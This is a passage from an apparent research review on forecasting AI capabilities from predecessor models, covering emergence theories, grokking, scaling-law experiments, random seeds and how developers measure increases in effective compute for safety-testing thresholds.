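In this theory, doubling both parameters and data roughly doubles the number of quanta a model learns. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models, and at that value the doubling lowers the reducible loss by less than 6%. A new model trained with four times the compute could therefore learn about as many new quanta as its predecessor learned in total, with little change in loss. A dangerous ability that depends on just one of those new quanta will be absent in the predecessor and complete in the new model, while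 one that depends on many quanta spread along the order in which models learn them will improve gradually.

The order also implies a limit on what the new model can learn. With β at 0.083, the quantum at rank 2n is used about 47% as often as the quantum at rank n. A skill used less than half as often in predicting the training text as the rarest skill the predecessor learned should still be out of reach. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities from such frequencies, but nobody has a reliable list of quanta. A developer can also raise a skill's frequency by adding training data about it, so the limit holds only if the data mixture stays much the same.

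The philosopher Havlík (2025) takes a more pessimistic view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that researchers cannot derive a model's abilities from its data or individual neurons and can discover them only by training the model. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out inferring from earlier models that a new model lacks an ability, because that inference requires a reliable statistical pattern rather than a derivation.

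The evidence that real language models learn in quanta is mixed. Across the Pythia models, loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but for most words it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They call discreteness their riskiest assumption and add that quanta may depend on one another. If so, a model that learned one missing prerequisite might soon gain several abilities.

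*Position* (2025) describes an alternative in which learning itself follows an S-shaped curve, so a skill can appear quickly without being all-or-nothing. If this is correct, a model tested at the right moment during training would have the skill half learned, so frequent tests would give some warning.

### Combining skills

Most dangerous tasks need several skills at once, so the argument tree lists a single missing skill as a reason to doubt that abilities improve smoothly. Arora and Goyal model this by assuming that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that a reader needs all of them to answer questions about it. They also assume that a model's errors on these questions track its reducible loss. They then prove that when the reducible loss halves, the model becomes at least as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Another halving brings groups of four to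 the same level.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the reducible loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or 100 times the compute. Reaching that takes more than three successive fourfold increases in compute. Arora and Goyal therefore describe emergence as slow, and their theory looks reassuring for small increases in compute.

However, the results are lower bounds on how much a model improves, and Arora and Goyal say that the actual gains could be higher. An argument that a model lacks a capability needs an upper bound. The guarantee also covers most skills on average, in text like the training data. The theory cannot predict how fast loss falls within a particular field such as mathematics or coding, so a model could improve much faster at the skills needed for a cyberattack without contradicting it.

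The theory also weakens a common argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is that its training data never included the necessary combination of skills. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10^16 possible groups of four, far more than any training set could contain. Arora and Goyal show that a model can become competent at most of these combinations without training examples of them.

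Other assumptions about how skills combine do produce sudden gains. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model that has seen enough text combining skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, can also combine skills 1 and 3. These links form a network, and the ability to combine skills goes through a phase transition, changing rapidly around a critical point. Whether a small step is safe then depends on how close the predecessor was to that point.

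According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), neither the quantization theory nor the skill-composition theory specifies what the basic skills are or how models combine them in practice. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot tell how many of the skills needed for a dangerous task were missing from the previous model.

### Delayed generalization

An ability can also appear suddenly during a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a model with only about 400,000 parameters on half of the entries in a table of division with remainders. The model got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, apparently by memorising them. It showed almost no ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps, then became nearly perfect at around a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

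The timing was very sensitive to the amount of data. In a related task, when the model was trained on around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) adds that researchers often find a critical amount of data at which generalization first becomes possible, and that models generalize sooner with more data beyond that point. A predecessor trained on slightly less than the critical amount would fail every test, and a slightly larger dataset could be enough for its successor to pass. In such a case, a small increase in compute doesn't usefully bound the change in ability.

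It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which usually see each piece of text about once. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, where it was usually less dramatic. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the delay shrank as the dataset grew.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Benchmark performance rose after the loss on related training text had levelled off, at different times for different groups of data and with longer delays for harder material. A developer who sees the loss flatten might therefore wrongly assume that the model's abilities have stopped changing too.

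Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so pretraining may not explain all of the delay. They also object to defining grokking by training loss alone. In their own experiments, with models of at most 130 million parameters, they compared grammar questions whose key phrases had appeared in the training text with questions whose key phrases had not. The main model reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first for five of the six kinds of grammar tested. This suggests that a delay also occurs in ordinary pretraining, but the skills were simple and training lasted only 2,000 steps.

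A model can gain an ability suddenly without first memorising its training data. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models trained on each example only once did badly on both training and test examples, then abruptly mastered the whole task. They had already developed useful internal features, but these had not improved their scores, so a developer who looked only at scores would have had no warning.

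Changes in method can also make the jump happen earlier. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model, then copied the input embeddings it had learned (the numbers that represent each input) into a larger one. The larger model generalized without the delay, even though the small model had performed far from perfectly on the task.

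## Controlled experiments: predicting larger models from smaller ones

The theories do not establish how steeply a particular ability rises between two models, so researchers have tried to measure it. In the cleanest experiments, one team trains models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, then tries to predict the largest model's results from the others. This is the best case for inferring a model's abilities from its predecessors, because the methods claim in the argument tree is true by design and the team knows how much compute separates the models. If prediction fails under these conditions, a developer who has also changed the data and the post-training has little reason to expect better predictions.

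### Emergent abilities and the dispute over metrics

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. Scores typically stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose well above it. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, three-digit addition appeared in the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Four- and five-digit addition appeared only in the 175-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. On a benchmark of simple arithmetic, Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before their scores rose, so one family's threshold was a poor predictor of the other's.

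Results on the Word in Context test, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show the risk of explaining failures too readily. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Google then scaled up PaLM, which had the same basic design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and performance rose sharply. More compute was enough to overcome the failure, even though the developers' technical explanation for it had been plausible.

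These steps were large, however. The two GPT-3 models differ about 13-fold in training compute and the two PaLM models about ninefold, with no model of the same family in between. Wei and colleagues' examples show that an ability can appear within a roughly tenfold increase, but not whether it can appear within a fourfold one.

Wei and colleagues also found that some techniques help only larger models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions harmed the performance of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and helped at 10^23, although another team soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Testers who drop a technique because it did nothing for the predecessor could therefore miss a dangerous ability that it would bring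 out in the new model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric, such as all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave credit for partly correct sums, the ability to add improved gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine.

Wei and colleagues had similarly found that, on six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They said this didn't let them predict when accuracy would rise. They also said harsh scoring could not fully explain emergence, because many emergent tasks were classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

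In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found emergence on two standard multiple-choice tests even when they scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. For example, a larger model might raise its probability for the right option from 20% to 30% but get the question wrong because it also raises its probability for one wrong option from 15% to 35%.

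Both sides accept that a pass-or-fail test can show no progress while a model is improving, so both should distrust a safety argument that rests only on the predecessor's failed test. They disagree about whether a better measurement of the predecessor would have given warning of the new capability. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it would, which gives developers a reason to look for one.

### Forecasting GPT-4

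The best-known successful forecast used a smooth metric of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using only models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, it also registered a prediction of how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

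The HumanEval forecast assumed that

−average[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k),

where the average is over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem on 1% of attempts, and a model with 1,000 times the compute solves it on half of them. Then k is about 0.27, and a fourfold increase in compute from the small model raises the pass rate from 1% to about 4%. An ability that follows this law gives plenty of notice.

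OpenAI could use the law only for problems that the small models sometimes solved, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. A dangerous task that the predecessor has never completed is more like the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. So the GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that developers can extrapolate from partial success, even over a thousandfold increase in compute, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when the earlier models have always failed.

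OpenAI also described a trend that reversed with GPT-4. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models did do worse as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better. This is one task, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in compute the reversal took.

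### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer whose current models all score at chance on a task can predict whether the next model will do better. This is the harder problem, and the one closest to the inference from predecessors. Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further.

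They measured scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes from the same family performed about equally well when their losses were equal. They then described a model's score on a task as flat up to a certain point and rising in a straight line afterwards:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning many snapshots of a small model on different amounts of task data showed how E depends on the number of examples, D. The relationship fitted the curve E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. Extending this curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt forecasts the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

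Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Without fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter snapshots scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, while the larger models rose above chance by the end of training. The forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value on every benchmark. Snell and colleagues then withheld the later 3-billion-parameter snapshots to find out how early the method would have worked.

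| Benchmark | What it tests | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

The multiples compare the most heavily trained model used for the forecast with the first model that had the ability. A fourfold increase in effective compute would have required new tests of Opus 4.1. That is at the upper end of the multiples over which this method worked, and about twice the multiples for two of the four benchmarks. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones failed, narrowly and probably because of noise.

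The standard for success was also generous. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained with about 10^22 FLOP, would need nearly five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error in compute was about as large as the furthest the method can forecast ahead. Many of the forecasts made with all the snapshots were much closer than that. The uncertainty was mostly about whether the ability would appear later than predicted, which would not undermine a safety argument.

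Changing the training data moved the threshold. OpenLLaMA's second version differs from the first only in its training text, but its models rose above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss on a common body of text. For MMLU, the method correctly predicted this earlier rise, but only after Snell and colleagues refitted it to the second version's small models. A developer who reused the first version's threshold would have expected the ability to appear later than it did.

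Snell and colleagues also tried their method on a harder test, the APPS programming problems, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that improvement would begin at around 325 billion parameters, probably between 250 and 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that fine-tuning a predecessor on the task is a more informative test than prompting alone. A model that fails when prompted may be just below the threshold for success or far below it. If it also fails after fine-tuning on plenty of good examples, it is more likely to be far below, so a slightly larger model is less of a concern. If it starts to succeed after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the next model may succeed when only prompted.

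### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Success on four benchmarks is weak evidence of how common predictable scaling is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of several sizes on well-known bodies of text. It looked for a smooth curve linking each task's score to the models' loss on separate text, and found a close fit for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

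The 61% figure is mainly evidence about whether a developer can assume a smooth curve. It is not the chance that a new model will surprise its developer, because only some of the irregular patterns involve a hidden ability that appears suddenly. A task on which small models all score at chance also looks trendless, and may stay that way through another modest increase in scale. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators have to establish predictable scaling for each task before relying on it. For a dangerous task that every earlier model failed, there may be no evidence that could establish it.

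The trend a task shows can depend on the experimental setup. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, three showed different trends in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one team's models because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in the other team's models, which covered a wider range. A company that compares two or three recent models of similar strength could make the same mistake and conclude that performance has levelled off when it is still improving.

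Comparing models by loss can mislead if their training data differ. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different bodies of text, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to performance. But one group appeared much better than the other at the same loss when they measured it on programming code. On a second task, the same change reversed which group seemed to be ahead. A claim that the new model is "only slightly better" can therefore depend on which text the developer used to measure loss.

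### Identical recipes, different abilities

Training involves chance, but all these experiments treat a model's abilities as a consequence of its recipe alone. Developers start with random parameters and usually shuffle the data, and a number called the seed determines both. Researchers normally train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a jump in ability is due to scale or luck.

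In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing, even though models of the same size differed only in their seed. Depending on the seed, performance could improve smoothly or jump suddenly as model size increased.

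The average over all seeds improved much more smoothly. Size mainly affected the probability that a training run would succeed. The ability first appeared at a fairly definite size (three layers in one series), but most runs at that size still failed, and the typical result jumped only in larger models. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues then used two real language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training these from scratch dozens of times was impractical, so they randomly reset the final layers and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%,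 the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format reliably from the same mixture. The split therefore had more to do with learning how to answer than with knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about dangerous expertise than the benchmark's name suggests. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss on the answers, which is evidence against the view that metrics create all such jumps.

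The distribution of the models' loss on their training text was smooth across seeds, with a single peak, so it did not show the split. Two models can therefore score similarly on the measure that developers use for effective compute even if only one has a given ability.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary pretraining in Pythia, the open model family that Michaud and colleagues used to test their theory of quanta. It compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Models abruptly learned to do this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models also learned sooner on average.

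Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the first snapshot with the ability into the snapshot just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier snapshot had failed the test despite having nearly everything it needed, as we would expect if it lacked a single skill, the case in which the smoothness claim fails.

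Chance makes the inference less certain, however accurately compute is measured. Suppose a training recipe produces a dangerous ability in 40% of runs at the predecessor's size and in 60% at the new model's. Even if the predecessor lacks the ability, the new model has a 60% chance of having it. At the 95% confidence level, one run without the ability rules out only probabilities above 95% at that size, and three runs of the same size without it rule out only those above 63%.

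Two things limit this worry. Seeds seem to matter most near the size at which an ability first becomes possible, and in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, luck stopped mattering for the repetition task in the larger models. Also, if a developer makes the new model by training the predecessor further, the two share a starting point and their luck is not independent, so the calculation applies mainly to a new pretraining run. Nobody has trained a frontier model from dozens of seeds, so we don't know how much luck affects the hardest abilities of the largest models.

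### How far a well-run experiment can reach

Some failures of prediction come from poor experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws often seem to break down in small models mainly because researchers carelessly set hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that are chosen before training. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

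Larger models are less sensitive to their settings. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Because bad tuning hurts small models more than large ones, part of the gain from scaling up comes from a reduction in that harm. A trend drawn through badly tuned small models will therefore be wrong about what larger models will lack.

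The good law held from 34 million to 268 million parameters, which is about 64 times the compute if data grow in proportion. Beyond that range, small errors in the fit grew larger. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each size agreed near the data but then diverged, because each gave a different estimate of the minimum possible loss. In a comparison of two model designs, which one did better at much larger scales depended on whether they shared the same minimum. A careful experiment can therefore readily predict loss a fourfold step ahead.

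The 2026 study infers abilities from loss by relying on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal, whatever their size or design. A check on a few easy tasks was consistent with this. If it holds generally, a small fall in loss limits how different the new model can be, though a developer still has to find out which abilities come with the lower loss. Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the rule, since runs on the same data split into groups that could not be distinguished by training loss. The rule may hold for the average run but fail near a threshold. It also fails when the training data change, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, and developers rarely keep the data fixed from one commercial model to the next.

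Measurements made on expert solutions may be useful for forecasting in more cases than loss is. Patel and colleagues, who used them to forecast scores on easy benchmarks, also tracked them on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They extrapolated from partway through the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model to the end, about four times as much compute, and were off by an average of 3% of the measurement's full range. During post-training, they extrapolated to nearly twice the compute with an error of 3.8%. These errors are for predictions of how highly the model rates an expert's steps, not how often it solves the problems itself.

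Some individual forecasts also missed by much more than the average error. On the easy benchmarks, Patel and colleagues' forecast was off by 0.3 percentage points for HellaSwag but by 6.9 for OpenBookQA, a science test. A simple curve in training steps was almost exactly right for OpenBookQA. No single measurement worked best in every case. A developer who allowed a margin of 5 points would have drawn sound conclusions from most of these forecasts but not from the worst, and would not have known in advance which forecasts to trust.

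### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

The experiments that had to predict an ability from models that lacked it used small models. Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on models with at most 13 billion parameters. The first of these to pass the MMLU threshold did so at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-hundredth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI made its forecast, but the company published too little about the training for anyone else to repeat the forecast.

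The tasks were also short and public, and none measured a dangerous capability. Snell and colleagues cite biological risk, deception and malicious software as reasons for such forecasts, but their hardest task was APPS, where they could not check their forecast. Many of the most serious dangers would arise with agents that must combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for such agents, and Patel and colleagues have not tested their measurements on agents.

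The other large difference is that these experiments keep the training recipe fixed. Apart from Patel and colleagues' short extrapolation during post-training, they cover only pretraining, while developers now often improve a model by changing its post-training, its tools or how long it reasons. Effective compute combines changes that the experiments deliberately excluded, so a forecast that works across a fourfold increase in scale in a controlled series can't be assumed to work across a fourfold increase in effective compute.

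Developers could close some of this gap themselves. They have snapshots of their own models, private tests of dangerous abilities, and staff who can fine-tune on a few hundred expert examples, which was often enough data for the most useful measurements in Snell and colleagues' work. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers published such forecasts for dangerous tasks and then fully tested the finished models, the results would show how often they were right to expect a small improvement in capability.

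## Measuring effective compute, and comparing it between developers

When a developer has changed the data, architecture and post-training as well as the amount of compute, anyone arguing that the step was modest has to convert all these changes into an equivalent amount of extra compute.

### Reading the increase off a scaling curve

The developer starts with a baseline recipe, normally the predecessor's architecture, data and training settings. It uses this recipe to train models with several different amounts of compute, scores them on a fixed test and fits a curve to the results. The developer then scores the new model on the same test and finds the amount of compute at which the baseline curve reaches that score. Dividing this amount by the predecessor's compute gives K, the increase in effective compute.

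If the test is loss on a body of text, and the baseline follows a power law with exponent α, the calculation is

K = (r_old / r_new)^(1/α),

where r_old and r_new are the reducible losses of the predecessor and the new model. Take a predecessor with the Chinchilla figures used earlier: a total loss of 1.857, of which 0.247 is reducible, and α of 0.15. If the new model's loss is 1.814, K is 3.6. If a small error in the measurement gives 1.809 instead, K is 4.2. Under a rule that requires full testing after a fourfold increase, an error of 0.005 in the loss would change the decision.

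The calculation also relies on an unobserved part of the curve, because the predecessor is usually the largest model trained with the old recipe, and few companies would pay to train a bigger one with outdated methods just to check. This is a fairly minor problem for a fourfold step, since well-tuned scaling laws have held over larger extrapolations in small models.

Outside researchers can rarely fit such a curve, so they often settle for a lower bound. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. In the running example, compute doubled and better methods had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8, so effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6. When a small model with an improvement beats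 a large model without it, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters and can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

### The baseline, the test and the scale

K depends on what the test measures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The Pile looked much less efficient on these benchmarks than OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Pile includes medical papers, program code and patents, and Patel and Han suggest that little of this helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. It might help a good deal with biology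 or hacking. A developer who switched from OpenWebText to the Pile could therefore measure a fall in effective compute while a dangerous ability rose.

Whether a training recipe looks better or worse than an older one can even depend on the test. At the largest budget Patel and Han used, the NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks but better on loss measured on educational web pages. To deal with this, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This makes sense, but the result then depends on the weights. If a model improves tenfold on biology texts and hardly at all on code, an average can make both improvements look moderate.

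The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, trained with more compute every year. Compared with the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, the efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year. The same models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, so against that baseline the growth is zero.

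This happens because some recipes improve faster with scale than others. Suppose the reducible loss of an old recipe is proportional to C^−0.10 and that of a new recipe to C^−0.15. To match the new recipe at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.5, so the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^0.5 and is ten times larger for a model with 100 times the compute. A developer who doubles compute without changing the new recipe would record a 2.8-fold (2^1.5) increase in effective compute relative to the old recipe.

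Gundlach and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. Their LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Both sets of models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the gap kept widening as the models grew.

### How fast training methods improve

A developer who has no good measurement of efficiency might use a published rate of progress instead. The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

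N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y0)),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln(2)/(a + b) years. Ho and colleagues put this at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

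This rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues are wary of that figure, partly because no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. They also say their approach cannot give reliable results for short periods or single innovations, which a developer needs to know about when comparing two successive models.

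Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by adding up individual innovations. At small scales, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, which rose to 3,360-fold when they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the extrapolated gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from companies getting more out of these two old ones by spending more on compute. However, the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the total is sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent.

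*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress using a line that relates ability to the logarithm of training compute. If progress moves the whole line up, every developer gains equally, but if it makes the line steeper, developers with more compute gain more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them.

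Patel and Han's estimate for 2019 to 2025 is much lower, at 1.57-fold a year, with most of the gain coming from better data. Their experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and left out post-training and synthetic data. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

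The last column of the table shows what each rate would imply for a developer who doubles training compute over six months.

| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, tested at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
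| Ho and colleagues | Published results for 231 models | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Judgment based on several estimates, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 6.3-fold (2.8 to 14) |

Three of the four rates would put this developer's increase in effective compute below a fourfold threshold, and the fourth would put it well above. Averaging the rates would not help because they measure different things, so a developer needs to measure its own increase.

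### Cheaper use is a different quantity

People sometimes confuse these rates with the falling price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and puts the same trend at a fall of about 47% a quarter.

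The price of running a model can fall without any improvement in training, because chips get cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an efficiency gain of about threefold a year after trying to remove the effects of competition and hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation can make an existing ability far cheaper without adding anything to what the best models can do. A 13-fold fall in the price of running a model is therefore no evidence of a 13-fold rise in effective compute.

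Falling prices can still make a predecessor's failed test outdated, even though the model hasn't changed. After a year, someone with a fixed budget can buy about 13 times as many attempts at a task. If evaluators based their testing budget on what a criminal group could afford, the group could then make many more attempts than the evaluators did.

### What a pretraining measure leaves out

Anthropic's measure of effective compute applied only to pretraining. The company had no metric for later improvements such as fine-tuning, so it counted months instead. Yet a large share of recent progress has come from post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published this, but if it is right, a measure taken at the end of pretraining would have shown no increase over 18 months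 in which OpenAI's models improved greatly.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Too little public data exists on post-training compute to turn such results into a reliable trend. The only yearly rate Epoch AI lists for post-training is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

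Davidson and colleagues expressed the improvements from a range of earlier techniques as compute-equivalent gains. Most were above 5 and some were above 20. The table gives the training compute each technique needs as a share of the compute originally used to train the model, and the compute needed to run the model with the technique as a multiple of the compute needed without it.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Running cost |
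|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
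| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains also tend to be narrow, as the last row shows, while extra pretraining improves a model at almost everything. A broad measure of effective compute can therefore miss most of a narrow gain.

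Suppose the new model in the running example also gets better post-training, worth a fivefold increase in compute on the relevant tasks. If the gains multiply, the step in effective compute is 18-fold instead of 3.6-fold. In the controlled experiments described earlier, the best forecasts of abilities that small models lacked reached about 4.3-fold. On the logistic curve from the section on theory, if the predecessor succeeds 2% of the time, the new model would succeed 20% of the time with a slope of 2, and 76% with a slope of 4. An argument that looked reasonable for the pretrained model would therefore no longer work for the product people use.

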